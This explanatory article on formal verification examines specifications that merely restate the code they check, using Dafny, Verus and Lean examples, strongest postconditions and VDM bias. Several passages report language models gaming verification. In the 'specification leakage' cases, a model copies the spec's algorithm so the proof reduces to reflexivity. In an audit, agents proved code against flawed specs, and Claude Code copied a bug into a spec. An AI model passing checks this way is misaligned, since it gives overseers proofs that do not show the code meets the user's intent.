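# Specifications that restate the code they verify

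## What does a verifier prove, and what is a specification that restates the code?

A program verifier checks by mathematical proof whether code meets a formal specification, which describes in logical notation what the code must do. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Much of the research on verified code from language models uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus checks programs written in Rust, and Lean is a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

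A verifier checks code against a specification, and a successful proof establishes that the two agree. How useful that proof is depends on where the specification came from. If its writer transcribed the code's algorithm into logical notation, the proof succeeds even when the algorithm is wrong, because the specification contains the same mistake. Such a specification is a *restatement* of the code. An *intent-level* specification describes the desired result without repeating how the code computes it.

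### The Hoare triple

A function's specification consists of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before a call, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. It also includes any definitions these conditions use. Dafny and Verus mark preconditions with the keyword `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`.

This way of writing specifications goes back to 1969, when the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote a program between two assertions as P {Q} R. Later authors moved the braces to the assertions, giving the modern "Hoare triple" {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C is the code and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds at the end.

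Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as y is no larger than r. The postcondition is x = r + y × q together with r < y. It contains neither the subtraction nor the loop, so long division or a single hardware instruction would also satisfy it. Because the triple only covers runs in which C finishes, it holds even when y = 0 and the loop runs forever. Dafny also requires a proof that loops end. Hoare expected assertions in general to specify properties of the values and relationships between them. He also tied correctness to the user's intentions, which lie outside the program, and made the method conditional on someone being able to describe those intentions rigorously.

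The verifier also uses the postcondition, not the function's body, when it checks code that calls the function. The Verus guide has a small function, `octuple`, that doubles its argument three times. Without a postcondition, Verus cannot prove that `octuple(10)` equals 80, although it does. Once the programmer adds the postcondition that the result equals 8 times the argument, the proof succeeds.

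### Code, specification and proof in three languages

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, divides a verified program into the implementation, the specification and the proof artifacts. Proof artifacts are any extra text the verifier needs to confirm that the implementation meets the specification. The boundaries between these parts differ across the three languages.

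| | Code that runs | Functions usable in specifications | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `method`, `function` | `function`, `ghost function` | loop invariants, assertions, lemmas |
| Verus | `exec` functions | `spec` functions | loop invariants, `proof` functions and blocks |
| Lean | ordinary definitions | any definition, including `noncomputable` ones | theorems with proof scripts |

Dafny and Verus turn the code and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about things such as numbers and arrays. The solver cannot determine how many times a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass. Gauci (2018) explains in *Dafny* that after the loop, the verifier can use only two facts about it: the invariant holds and the loop condition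 is false. In Lean, the proof is usually a script of explicit steps, which a small trusted kernel checks.

The middle column of the table matters most for restatements. A *specification function* is a mathematical function defined for use in specifications, and the languages differ on whether it can also run. In Dafny 4, only the verifier uses a `ghost function`, while a plain `function` is also compiled. Course notes from the University of Maryland use a plain function, `Average`, directly in a postcondition. In Verus, `spec` functions are never compiled, and calling one from executable code produces an error. In Lean, the same definition can by default run in a program and appear in a theorem about that program. Definitions that have to be marked `noncomputable` cannot run, but the Lean reference manual recommends them for specification.

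### One loop, two specifications

Take a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty array of integers. In Dafny, with an intent-level specification, it looks like this:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
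    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines require the result to be at least as large as every element and equal to one of them. They form a *relational* specification because they state a relation between input and output, using the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and give no procedure for finding the output. Only one value can satisfy both lines. If m and m′ both did, each would be an element and therefore at most the other, so they would be equal. Dafny's test suite contains nearly the same example, for a sequence instead of an array, and that file, Debian's *maximum.dfy*, includes a lemma about this uniqueness called `MaximumIsUnique`. Técnico Lisboa, an engineering school, sets its students a close variant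 and asks for conditions that "state the intent of the method".

The other specification starts from a recursive function:

```dafny
function MaxRec(a: array<int>, n: int): int
  requires 1 <= n <= a.Length
  reads a
  decreases n
{
  if n == 1 then a[0]
  else if a[n-1] > MaxRec(a, n-1) then a[n-1]
  else MaxRec(a, n-1)
}

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m == MaxRec(a, a.Length)
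```

`MaxRec(a, n)` processes the first n elements, and `MaxRec(a)` is shorthand for the call on the whole array. The body of `Max` is unchanged, except that one invariant, `m == MaxRec(a, i)`, replaces the two with quantifiers. The recursion matches the loop case by case. When n = 1, it returns `a[0]`, the loop's starting value. Otherwise, it compares the next element with the best so far and keeps the larger, as the loop body does. To check the invariant, the verifier unfolds the definition of `MaxRec` once, which gives the same comparison on both sides of the equation. The proof never uses the fact that the result is a maximum.

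Specifications of this shape are common in teaching material, so the shape alone doesn't indicate carelessness. A University of Scranton (2025) course file specifies a summing loop by a recursive function, `sumOfRange`. Its author first wrote the recursion to split off the lowest number, then commented that line out and split off the highest instead. Both versions define the same sum, but only the second matches the loop's additions step for step, which presumably explains the change. In the Lean tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, one theorem equates a summing loop with the library's own `sum`, while another establishes that a duplicate-finding loop returns true exactly when the list has no duplicates. The Verus guide uses both styles for one function. It defines the minimum of two numbers by an if-then-else and uses that specification function in the postcondition of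 an executable function. It then gives the intent-level description in a separate lemma about the specification function, which proves that the minimum is no larger than either number and equal to one of them.

### Restatements and weak specifications

People who worry about bad specifications usually have a different fault in mind. A *weak* specification accepts wrong outputs. For the array [3, 7, 5] the possible postconditions compare as follows:

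| Postcondition | Results that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| `true` | every integer |
| `m >= 0` | 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| m is at least every element | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
| m equals some element | 3, 5, 7 |
| both of the last two | 7 |
| `m == MaxRec(a)` | 7 |

(The condition `m >= 0` has a further defect. For an array of negative numbers it rejects the right answer.)

Weak specifications turn up in published work. Zhao and colleagues reproduce one from an earlier benchmark, VeriCoding, for finding the length of an array's longest increasing subsequence, the longest sequence of rising values that can be picked in order, with skips allowed. The Dafny and Verus versions require only that the result lie between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Lahiri (2026) discusses a subtler case in *Intent Formalization*, a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for finding the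 elements two arrays have in common. It requires that everything in the result appear in both arrays and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, yet the empty list satisfies it whatever the arrays contain. Making the one-way implication two-way repairs it, because every shared element must then appear in the result.

Finding a wrong output that a specification accepts shows that the specification is weak. No such output exists for `m == MaxRec(a)`, which accepts exactly one result for each array, the correct one. A restatement can be as precise as any specification, but its only source is the code. This does harm only when the code is wrong, because the specification then requires the code's wrong answer just as precisely.

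### Copying in either direction

A finished file that contains both `MaxRec` and the loop gives no clue as to which came first. If the code came first and somebody derived the specification from it, the specification is a restatement. If the specification came first and the programmer, or a model, took the algorithm from it, the name for what happened is *specification leakage*. Leakage can be very direct. Since `MaxRec` above is a plain Dafny function, this body satisfies the postcondition:

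```dafny
{ m := MaxRec(a, a.Length); }
```

The verifier then has to show that `MaxRec(a)` equals `MaxRec(a)`. Declaring the function `ghost`, or working in Verus, prevents executable code from calling it, but a model can still rewrite the same recursion as executable code. This matters for benchmark design. Zhao and colleagues, for example, avoid recursive definitions in their specifications of dynamic-programming problems.

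Both kinds of copying lead to a proof that two copies of one algorithm compute the same thing. That would be true of any algorithm, good or bad, so the proof is almost no evidence that this one suits the task. The harm differs because, with leakage, someone other than the code's author wrote the specification and may have checked it carefully. If the specification is right, so is the copied code, but the proof doesn't show that the code's author could have solved the problem unaided. That matters a good deal in a benchmark and much less in a product. With a restatement, the specification has no such outside author, and nothing in the file represents what the user wanted.

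The case for verification assumes that the specification comes from outside the code, or is at least simpler than the code. The official guide to Dafny promises a proof that code matches its annotations, but adds in parentheses "assuming they are correct, of course!" Gauci explains that this seemed reasonable because annotations are shorter and more direct than code, so people should make fewer mistakes in them. That reasoning doesn't apply to `MaxRec`, which is about as long as the loop it describes and no more direct.

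A verifier is less likely to catch a misreading of the task when one language model writes both the code and the specification. A person who writes the specification separately may also misread the task, but probably not in the same way as the programmer, so the verifier will report a mismatch. A model that writes both in answer to a single request can put the same misreading into each, and if it writes the code first, it can copy the algorithm into the specification. The remaining safeguard is a human reader. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, and Zhao and colleagues want human oversight to move from implementation details to specifications. A reader can check "at least every element, and equal to one of them" against the request in a few seconds. To judge `MaxRec`, the same reader has to trace a recursion to work out what it computes, which is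 the kind of code review the specification was supposed to make unnecessary.

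## Why does the proof succeed, and what does it still establish?

A program always matches an accurate description of itself, even if the program is faulty. The exact version of this observation in Hoare logic uses the *strongest postcondition*, the most precise statement that is true after a piece of code has run.

### The strongest postcondition

Write sp(C, P) for the strongest postcondition of code C when the precondition P holds at the start. It is true in every state that C can end in, and it implies every other condition that is true in all of those states. Gordon and Collavizza (2010), in *Forward with Hoare*, connect it with the "strongest verifiable consequents" that the computer scientist Robert Floyd discussed in 1967. They also list rules for computing it from the text of a program:

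| Code C | sp(C, P) |
|---|---|
| `skip` (do nothing) | P |
| `x := E` | for some v, x = E[v/x] and P[v/x] |
| `C1; C2` | sp(C2, sp(C1, P)) |
| `if B then C1 else C2` | sp(C1, P and B) or sp(C2, P and not B) |

In the rule for assignment, E[v/x] is the expression E with v in place of x. The new name v stands for the value x had before the assignment. If x = 5 before `x := x + 1`, the rule gives "for some v, x = v + 1 and v = 5", which simplifies to x = 6.

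Take a three-line program whose author wanted m to end up as the larger of x and y:

```
m := 0;
if x > m { m := x; }
if y > m { m := y; }
```

There is no precondition, so P is simply "true". After the first line, m = 0. The second line branches: if x > 0, the assignment runs and m = x, and otherwise m stays at 0. The third line splits each of those cases again, which gives four:

| Inputs | Value of m |
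|---|---|
| x > 0 and y > x | y |
| x > 0 and y ≤ x | x |
| x ≤ 0 and y > 0 | y |
| x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 | 0 |

This table is the strongest postcondition, and its last row contains a bug. For x = −3 and y = −1 it requires m = 0, although the larger number is −1.

{P} C {Q} holds exactly when sp(C, P) implies Q. Suppose Q is the intent-level postcondition that m is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The first three rows of the table imply Q but the fourth does not, so a verifier rejects the program. If Q is instead the table itself, which is sp(C, P), then the condition is that sp(C, P) implies itself, which is true for any C.

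Zimmerman and DiVincenzo (2024), in *Gradual Exact Logic*, also prove this directly, by induction on the structure of the program C, and no step depends on what C is for. If C does nothing, P is still true afterwards. For an assignment, the formula in the table of rules follows from Hoare's assignment rule. For a sequence, the strongest postcondition of the first part serves as the precondition of the second. For a branch, each arm makes its own half of the "or" true.

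So anyone who reasons correctly from the code alone arrives at sp(C, P) or a weaker condition that sp(C, P) implies, and the code satisfies either one. Verification can fail only if the writer made a copying mistake or used knowledge from elsewhere, such as what people normally mean by a name like `Max`.

Strongest postconditions have legitimate uses. Gordon and Collavizza mention reverse engineering, where someone computes one to find out what old code does. Their example is a four-line program with a helper variable and two branches. For inputs with I < J, its strongest postcondition simplifies to R = J − I, which no longer mentions the helper variable. A reader can easily see that this is the distance between two numbers and then decide whether the program was meant to compute a distance.

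Loops make the strongest postcondition harder to compute. The rule for a `while` loop refers to the strongest postcondition of the same loop, so applying it repeatedly may never finish, and Gordon and Collavizza note that no general method exists. Zimmerman and DiVincenzo leave loops out of their language. The states a loop can end in still have a strongest description, which the loop satisfies by definition, but someone has to find a way to write it down. One way is to use a recursive specification function, which can express the loop's result without unrolling the loop. In effect, `m == MaxRec(a)` describes the result of the loop in `Max`, just as the four-row table describes the result of the three lines above.

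### A maximum that starts at zero

The same bug fits into the array example. Suppose the programmer starts the running maximum at 0 instead of `a[0]`, and whoever writes the specification transcribes the loop faithfully:

```dafny
function MaxRec0(a: array<int>, n: int): int
  requires 0 <= n <= a.Length
  reads a
  decreases n
{
  if n == 0 then 0
  else if a[n-1] > MaxRec0(a, n-1) then a[n-1]
  else MaxRec0(a, n-1)
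}

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m == MaxRec0(a, a.Length)
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant m == MaxRec0(a, i)
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

On [−3, −1] the loop compares −3 with 0, then −1 with 0, and returns 0. `MaxRec0` makes the same two comparisons and also returns 0. The method verifies because the recursion matches the loop case by case, just as in the correct version. The method returns the right answer for any array with at least one non-negative element, so a few casual tests would probably miss the bug too.

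The same body fails verification against the intent-level postcondition. For [−3, −1], it returns 0, which satisfies the first `ensures` line because it is larger than both elements, but violates the second because neither element is 0. No loop invariant can make the proof succeed, because the body does not satisfy the postcondition.

Dafny's error message alone wouldn't show whether the code violates the specification. Dafny's guide says a failed proof has two main causes, which can be difficult to tell apart. The specification may be inconsistent with the code, or the verifier may be unable to prove something that is true. Here the array [−3, −1] is a counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

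### From reflexivity to induction

The more closely the specification matches the code, the less work the proof takes. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models write and verify loop-based code in Lean, and one of its examples shows the extreme case. The task is to count the array elements below a threshold. The postcondition contains a fold, an expression that goes through the array and adds 1 to a count for each element below the threshold. The model's code computes the identical fold and returns it. Both sides are then the same expression, so the proof "reduces to reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself. This is specification leakage, since the specification came first, but the proof would be the same if the specification had been copied from the code. It would also be the same if both copies contained the same mistake,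 such as "at most the threshold" in place of "below the threshold".

An exercise in Dafny's guide deliberately leads students to write a specification that restates the code. They use a function `abs` in the postcondition of a method `Abs`, then use it in the method's body as well. The guide comments that there is not much point in having such a method.

When the code has the same recursion as the specification but not the same text, the verifier also has to unfold a definition. The Verus guide defines `triangle(n)` as 0 when n is 0 and as n + `triangle(n - 1)` otherwise, then verifies executable code with the same recursion. Verus replaces `triangle(n)` with its definition once. The recursive call's postcondition says that the call returns `triangle(n - 1)`, so the code's result matches the unfolded definition.

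Verus limits such replacements with a setting called fuel, which is 1 by default. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* explains that the verifier can't prove that `triangle(10)` equals 55 with this default. Yet the same amount of fuel is enough to prove that the code returns `triangle(n)` for every n the precondition allows, because the proof of agreement doesn't depend on working out any interesting value of the function.

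A loop checked against a recursion needs a real induction, with the loop invariant as the hypothesis. Course notes from the University of Washington give the argument once for a whole family of functions. Each function in the family has a starting value f(0) = h and a step f(i + 1) = g(i + 1, f(i)). The matching loop starts with s = h and i = 0, and every pass replaces s with g(i + 1, s) and adds 1 to i. The invariant is s = f(i), and the proof has three steps:

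1. On entry, s = h = f(0).
2. If s = f(i) before a pass, the new s is g(i + 1, f(i)), which is f(i + 1) by definition.
3. On exit i = n, so s = f(n).

This works for any h and any g. In the faulty `Max`, h is 0 and g returns the larger of `a[i]` and s. A version that kept the smaller of the two, or added them, would pass by the same three steps.

Some of these proofs still take effort. Verus' *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* includes a version of the triangle code that counts upwards and adds before it recurses. For this version, Verus can't rule out overflow (a sum too large for a 32-bit integer) by itself, so the programmer has to supply a lemma, proved by induction, that `triangle` never decreases as n grows. The loop in Verus' *Loops and invariants* needs the same lemma. This extra work only rules out overflow, so a difficult proof doesn't show that the specification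 was written independently of the code.

### What the proof is still worth

Some guarantees don't depend on the postcondition. Dafny proves that the faulty `Max` terminates, because `a.Length - i` decreases on every pass, and that `a[i]` never falls outside the array. It would prove both even if the postcondition were `true`. According to Dafny's guide, verification also rules out errors such as null dereferences and division by zero.

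Verus' overflow check shows that these guarantees can be useful. The guide's first attempt at recursive triangle code has the same recursion as its specification, but Verus rejects it because the code, unlike the specification, uses bounded numbers that can overflow. A precondition that `triangle(n)` be less than 2³² fixes this. Callers must then keep n at or below 92,681, a limit the programmer might otherwise have overlooked.

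The restatement adds a proof that the two copies agree, which catches a mistake made in only one of them. If the loop in `Max` stopped one element early while `MaxRec0` still covered the whole array, verification would fail. Agreement is more valuable when the two forms differ in a useful way. For instance, Dafny's guide checks a fast Fibonacci loop against the usual recursive definition, which takes exponential time to run but is a reasonable statement of what the programmer wants.

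A restatement is also useful when someone later edits the code. Dafny's guide points out that people may change a method without updating its comment, whereas Dafny checks the postcondition again. A restatement therefore works like a regression test that covers every input. Someone who rewrites `Max` for speed will get an error if any result changes.

The bug has the same protection. A maintainer who fixes the mistake by starting the loop from `a[0]` will also get an error, because the corrected code returns −1 for [−3, −1] and the specification requires 0. The fix can't verify until the maintainer changes the specification too. A hurried maintainer could easily conclude from the error that the fix was wrong.

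### No evidence about the choice of algorithm

None of these benefits is evidence that the algorithm is the one the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on whether specifications match their requirements, points out that the verifier receives only the specification, not the English request behind it.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) defines Beh(R), Beh(I) and Beh(S) as the sets of behaviours that the requirement, the implementation and the specification allow. A faithful specification has Beh(S) = Beh(R), so a faulty implementation fails verification, as the user needs it to. A specification that precisely restates the code has Beh(S) = Beh(I) instead, so verification compares the implementation with itself and never checks it against R.

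Code can also be proved against a wrong specification when the specification comes first. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, examined how agents built on three language models handled 81 flawed reference specifications when writing code and proofs. Attempting a proof led each agent to flag about half of the flaws. For most of the others, the agents still produced a valid proof (34 for Claude, 33 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Kimi). The agents could read the specification while they wrote the code, so they could satisfy it even where it misstated the intent.

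Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, found a counterpart of the faulty `Max` in a C compiler that Anthropic generated with its coding agent, Claude Code. One function in the compiler decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 permitted characters, but the list omits `n`, so it rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function's code, it included the 16-character rule as a requirement, so any later reasoning from that specification would miss the bug. The specifications were in English and a language model did the checking, so there was no formal proof, but the error was copied from code to specification in the same way. Claude Code based a second specification on how the rest of the compiler calls the function. This one required the function to recognise every reserved keyword,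 and the function failed. A short C program that sets a pointer to `nullptr` triggered the bug.

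## Can a restatement be recognised from its meaning alone?

A specification's meaning can be described by the input-output pairs it accepts. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the Verus specifications that language models write, counts a pair as accepted if the output satisfies the postcondition whenever the input satisfies the precondition. Two specifications that accept the same pairs are logically equivalent, even if they are written very differently. For many ordinary tasks, a restatement accepts the same pairs as an intent-level specification, so logic alone cannot distinguish them.

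### When only one output is right

Suppose the task fixes exactly one right output f(x) for every allowed input x, as it does for finding a maximum or sorting integers. The argument has four steps:

1. A specification that accepts every right output and no wrong one accepts (x, y) exactly when y = f(x).
2. Correct code returns f(x) for every allowed x.
3. An accurate restatement of that code accepts (x, y) exactly when y is what the code returns, so again exactly when y = f(x).
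4. The two specifications accept the same pairs, so each implies the other.

Sorting is a good case to check by hand because the two versions look so unlike each other. Here are two postconditions for a method that takes a sequence of integers s and returns r:

```dafny
// relational
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)

// restatement of insertion sort
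ensures r == InsertionSort(s)
```

The relational version requires r to be in order and to be a permutation of s, meaning that r and s have the same multiset (a count of how often each value occurs, ignoring order). This is the standard way to specify a sort, and *Systematic Software Development using VDM* (Jones, 1990) also splits the specification into these two parts. `InsertionSort` recursively sorts everything after the first element and then inserts that element where it belongs.

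The equation implies the relational version because inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted and adds only that number. By induction on the length, `InsertionSort(s)` is therefore a sorted permutation of s. For the other direction, let r and r′ be sorted permutations of s. Both begin with the smallest number in s, and removing it from each leaves two sorted permutations of the same shorter list. Repeating this until the lists are empty shows that r = r′. So `InsertionSort(s)` is the only sorted permutation of s.

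The same proof works for `r == MergeSort(s)`, so all three postconditions are equivalent. Whether the one with `InsertionSort` is a restatement depends on the code it specifies. It accepts the same input-output pairs whichever sort it is attached to, but it repeats the algorithm of an insertion sort and is an independent, executable description of what a merge sort should return.

A procedure that uses only accepted pairs therefore cannot tell a restatement of correct code from a statement of intent. This applies to tests, to searches for a wrong output that the specification accepts, and to the most thorough option, a logical comparison with a reference specification. Wang and colleagues make this comparison by trying to prove in Verus that the two preconditions imply each other and that the two postconditions do too. They applied it to 13,716 generated files for 762 tasks. Of the files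 that Verus had accepted, about 47% had specifications that it could prove equivalent to the reference. That is good evidence that those specifications suit their tasks, if the references do, but a specification transcribed from correct code would get the same result.

According to a footnote in the paper, a specification in practice always admits more behaviours than any implementation that satisfies it. Sorting integers is a counterexample, because the relational postcondition admits only the behaviour of a correct sort.

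A comparison may still flag a restatement by accident. The equivalence proof for sorting needs induction, and an SMT solver can't be relied on to find that unaided. Wang and colleagues treat a rejected implication as a failed proof attempt, not a confirmed difference. Failed attempts were the only evidence in 55% of the files their checks flagged. A recursive specification might well be flagged this way simply because it is hard to compare with a quantified one.

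If the code is wrong, comparing its restatement with a correct reference will reveal a difference, as it would for `MaxRec0`. But the difference shows only that the specification is wrong, and someone who misread the task could have written the same specification. The comparison also requires a correct reference, and someone who had one could verify the code against that instead.

### When several outputs are right

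The sorting proof depends on equal integers being interchangeable. If the elements are records sorted by date, two records with the same date can go in either order, but `InsertionSort` returns only one of those orders. The restatement then rejects the other order, which the relational version accepts.

Searching for a value shows this more simply. The task is to return an index at which x occurs in the sequence s, given that it occurs somewhere:

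```dafny
method Find(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x in s
  ensures 0 <= r < |s| && s[r] == x
```

For s = [5, 7, 5] and x = 5, this accepts both 0 and 2. Code that scans from the left returns 0, and a specification transcribed from that code has an extra condition:

```dafny
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> s[k] != x
```

Now only 0 is acceptable. The restatement implies the original postcondition but the original doesn't imply the restatement, so the restatement is strictly stronger.

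Jones, in *The Role of Proof Obligations in Software Design*, gives nearly the same pair of specifications for a function that finds an array element with some property p. One requires the smallest such index and the other permits any. He presents both as reasonable, which makes strictness an unreliable sign of restatement. Many users want the first occurrence, so for them the extra condition is part of the intent and the specification without it is too weak.

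Wang and colleagues encountered this ambiguity on a larger scale. In 1,599 of the 3,765 files that the comparison flagged, Verus could prove that the generated specification was at least as strong as the reference, but not the reverse. Some of these specifications may be too strong. In the `min_array` task, however, the reference was too weak because it didn't require the minimum to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted specifications, from five models, did require this. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to it.

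Tests are particularly poor at exposing an unwanted extra condition. The same study strengthened 72 postconditions in ways that the code still satisfied, and its test suites caught none of them. The suites took their correct outputs from running a reference implementation. A suite built this way from a left-to-right `Find` would contain the output 0 for [5, 7, 5] but never 2, which is the output that would expose the extra condition.

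One common measure of specification quality can favour the restatement. Lahiri describes scoring a specification by the fraction of altered outputs that it rejects. If the test expects 0 and the alteration changes it to 2, the first-index version scores higher than the any-index version because it rejects 2, even though 2 is also a correct answer. Lahiri uses a fraction because some tasks have several valid outputs, but a higher fraction still suggests a better specification.

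### Overspecification and its costs

The usual name for this fault is *overspecification*. Meyer (1985) listed it among seven "sins" of specification writers and defined it as including an element that describes a possible solution instead of the problem. By that definition, `r == InsertionSort(s)` is overspecified even though it excludes no correct output. *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, by Straub and Zelkowitz, defines a potential defect as a system that satisfies the specification but doesn't solve the user's problem. Bias, in their terms, requires that the specification exclude systems that would solve the problem. This narrower sense is more useful here, so from this point overspecification means that a specification rejects an output the task allows.

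A restatement of buggy code can have both faults. For [−3, −1], `MaxRec0` accepts 0, which is wrong, and rejects −1, which is right.

When the code is correct, overspecification usually causes problems later. Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a course note, warns that accidental features of an implementation become as mandatory as essential ones. For example, if the sequences passed to `Find` turn out to be sorted, a maintainer might replace the scan with a binary search. On [2, 5, 5, 5, 9] with x = 5, the binary search checks the middle element first and returns 2. This satisfies the any-index specification, but the first-index version requires 1, so verification fails and the maintainer has to slow the search down or change the specification.

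Changing the specification is harder once callers depend on it. A caller's proof may rely on `Find` returning the first match, perhaps without anyone noticing. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2023) call this the "Medusa effect", because whatever clients depend on turns to stone. A good specification limits the effect to intended promises.

A restatement can create extra proof work for callers even if it is logically equivalent to the intent. For example, a caller that sorts a list in order to run a binary search on it needs to know that the result is in order. The relational postcondition states this directly. With `r == InsertionSort(s)`, somebody has to prove by induction that `InsertionSort` produces sorted lists, and that proof is most of the correctness argument that the author of the sort avoided.

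Straub and Zelkowitz give an industrial example from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. The specifications for its satellite simulators contained much of the high-level design and assumed that the code would be written in FORTRAN. This was an advantage while every project used FORTRAN, because teams could reuse specifications along with code. The team on the first project to use another language, Ada, had to rewrite the specifications before it could start. Straub and Zelkowitz don't regard the original documents as necessarily biased, since FORTRAN really was a requirement at the time. It stopped being a requirement when Ada arrived, although the text of the specifications had not changed.

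### Implementation bias in VDM

Jones had already tried to define a related fault precisely. VDM, the Vienna Development Method, grew out of work at IBM's Vienna laboratory in the 1960s and 1970s. A VDM specification often describes a system by a *state*, built from mathematical objects such as sets and sequences, and operations that read or change it. The state serves only to explain the operations, but a careless choice of state can favour some implementations over others. Jones calls this *implementation bias*.

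Jones's textbook introduces bias with the example of a queue. The natural state is a sequence in which new elements are added at the end and removed from the front. The biased model has a sequence and a counter. Adding an element still extends the sequence, but removing one leaves the sequence unchanged, increases the counter by 1 and returns the element at that position. The sequence therefore keeps every element that has ever been in the queue. Users see identical behaviour from the two models.

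The difference appears when someone tries to prove an implementation correct. VDM's standard method uses a *retrieve function*, which maps each state of the implementation to the specification state it represents. With the natural model as the specification, this function is easy to write even for an implementation that keeps the history. It maps the sequence [a, b, c, d] with counter 1 to the queue [b, c, d]. With the biased model as the specification, an implementation that discards old elements has no retrieve function, because [b, c, d] doesn't determine what came before b. The standard proof rules therefore can't prove an ordinary queue correct, even though it behaves as specified.

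Jones calls a model biased with respect to a given set of operations if it has two different states that no sequence of those operations can distinguish. Testing for this doesn't require guessing at future implementations. The queue with history is biased because its states ([a, b, c], 1) and ([b, c], 0) differ but both behave as the queue [b, c] from then on.

Whether a model is biased depends on which operations the queue has. If removing an element no longer reveals it, users can't distinguish [a, b] from [c, d], and even the natural model becomes biased. The state then only needs to record the number of elements. If users can't remove elements at all, a single true-or-false value is enough, because they can only find out whether the queue is empty.

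The test catches redundant information in a hidden state. A restated sort or maximum has an input and an output but no hidden state, so the test doesn't apply to it. The test also misses the first-index version of `Find`, because the user can see whether it returns 0 or 2, and the test takes the visible behaviour of the operations as given. For the same reason, it can't detect a bug. A queue specification that wrongly returned the newest element could still have an unbiased state.

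The textbook also lists cases where a biased model is the better choice. If nobody knows yet which operations the system will need, a state tailored to the current ones makes later extension difficult. The clearest way to specify an average and a standard deviation is to store all the numbers, although an implementation can store less. Jones adds that he found very few biased specifications when he applied the test to existing ones, and that he doesn't expect people to do the proof routinely. In a later retrospective, *The Transition from VDL to VDM*, Jones (2001) called freedom from bias a "useful heuristic". By then, research with colleagues in Manchester had shown him cases that needed a more general proof method. The textbook's version of that method replaces the retrieve function with a relation, and it can prove an ordinary queue correct even against the biased model.

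His test is still a test of meaning, applied to states as well as outputs. Recognising a restatement of code that sorts or finds a maximum requires a different kind of information. Plausible candidates are the form of the specification's text, the origin of its content, and whether the specification would change if the code had a bug.

### The form of the text

The obvious clue is that `MaxRec` looks like the loop, while the intent-level specification doesn't. In a textbook, Jones compares the same two styles for the maximum of a set and objects that the recursive definition doesn't clearly expose the essential properties of the result. Both definitions describe the same function, so the objection is about form.

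But a writer can remove the procedure and keep the bug. Here is a specification for the faulty `Max`, whose running maximum starts at 0:

```dafny
  ensures m >= 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m == 0 || exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

This specification is purely relational and means exactly the same as `m == MaxRec0(a, a.Length)`, so the faulty code satisfies it. A language model told to avoid recursion could easily produce something like it from the code. A check on form would accept it, and might reject a specification of British income tax, which Jones says is very algorithmic because of how the tax works.

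Comparing a specification's wording with a reference doesn't show whether it restates the code. Wang and colleagues measure textual overlap between generated and reference specifications, but never flag a file on that basis, because equivalent specifications can use different words.

### The origin of the content

In the relational specification of the faulty `Max`, the 0 came from the code. A request for the largest element of an array would not mention it. This suggests asking where each condition came from. Straub and Zelkowitz reach a similar conclusion about bias, arguing that nobody can identify it from the requirements alone because it depends on where they came from. A constraint is legitimate if it comes from the problem, but the same constraint may be bias if it comes from a misconception. They agree that a specification should describe *what* and not *how*, but point out that this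 rule only shifts the problem, because a designer's decision about how to do something becomes part of what the programmer has to deliver.

Two people could write identical versions of `MaxRec0`, one of them by transcribing the code. The other could work from the English request, without ever having seen the code, and make the same mistake of starting at 0. On this criterion only the transcription is a restatement, even though both texts fail to catch the bug.

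Origins are also hard to establish. Straub and Zelkowitz concede that their definition gives no method for finding them. When a language model writes the specification, a condition may have no clear origin, because the request, the code and the name `Max` can all be in the same prompt, and any of them might have suggested the condition.

### Whether a bug would change the specification

A more direct test is to vary the code, giving the writer the correct `Max` and, separately, the version that starts at 0. If the specification changes from `MaxRec` to `MaxRec0`, it follows the code and can't be relied on to catch the code's mistakes. If both specifications require the largest element, the buggy version will fail verification. This test also detects the relational disguise, because the condition `m == 0` appears only when the code starts at 0.

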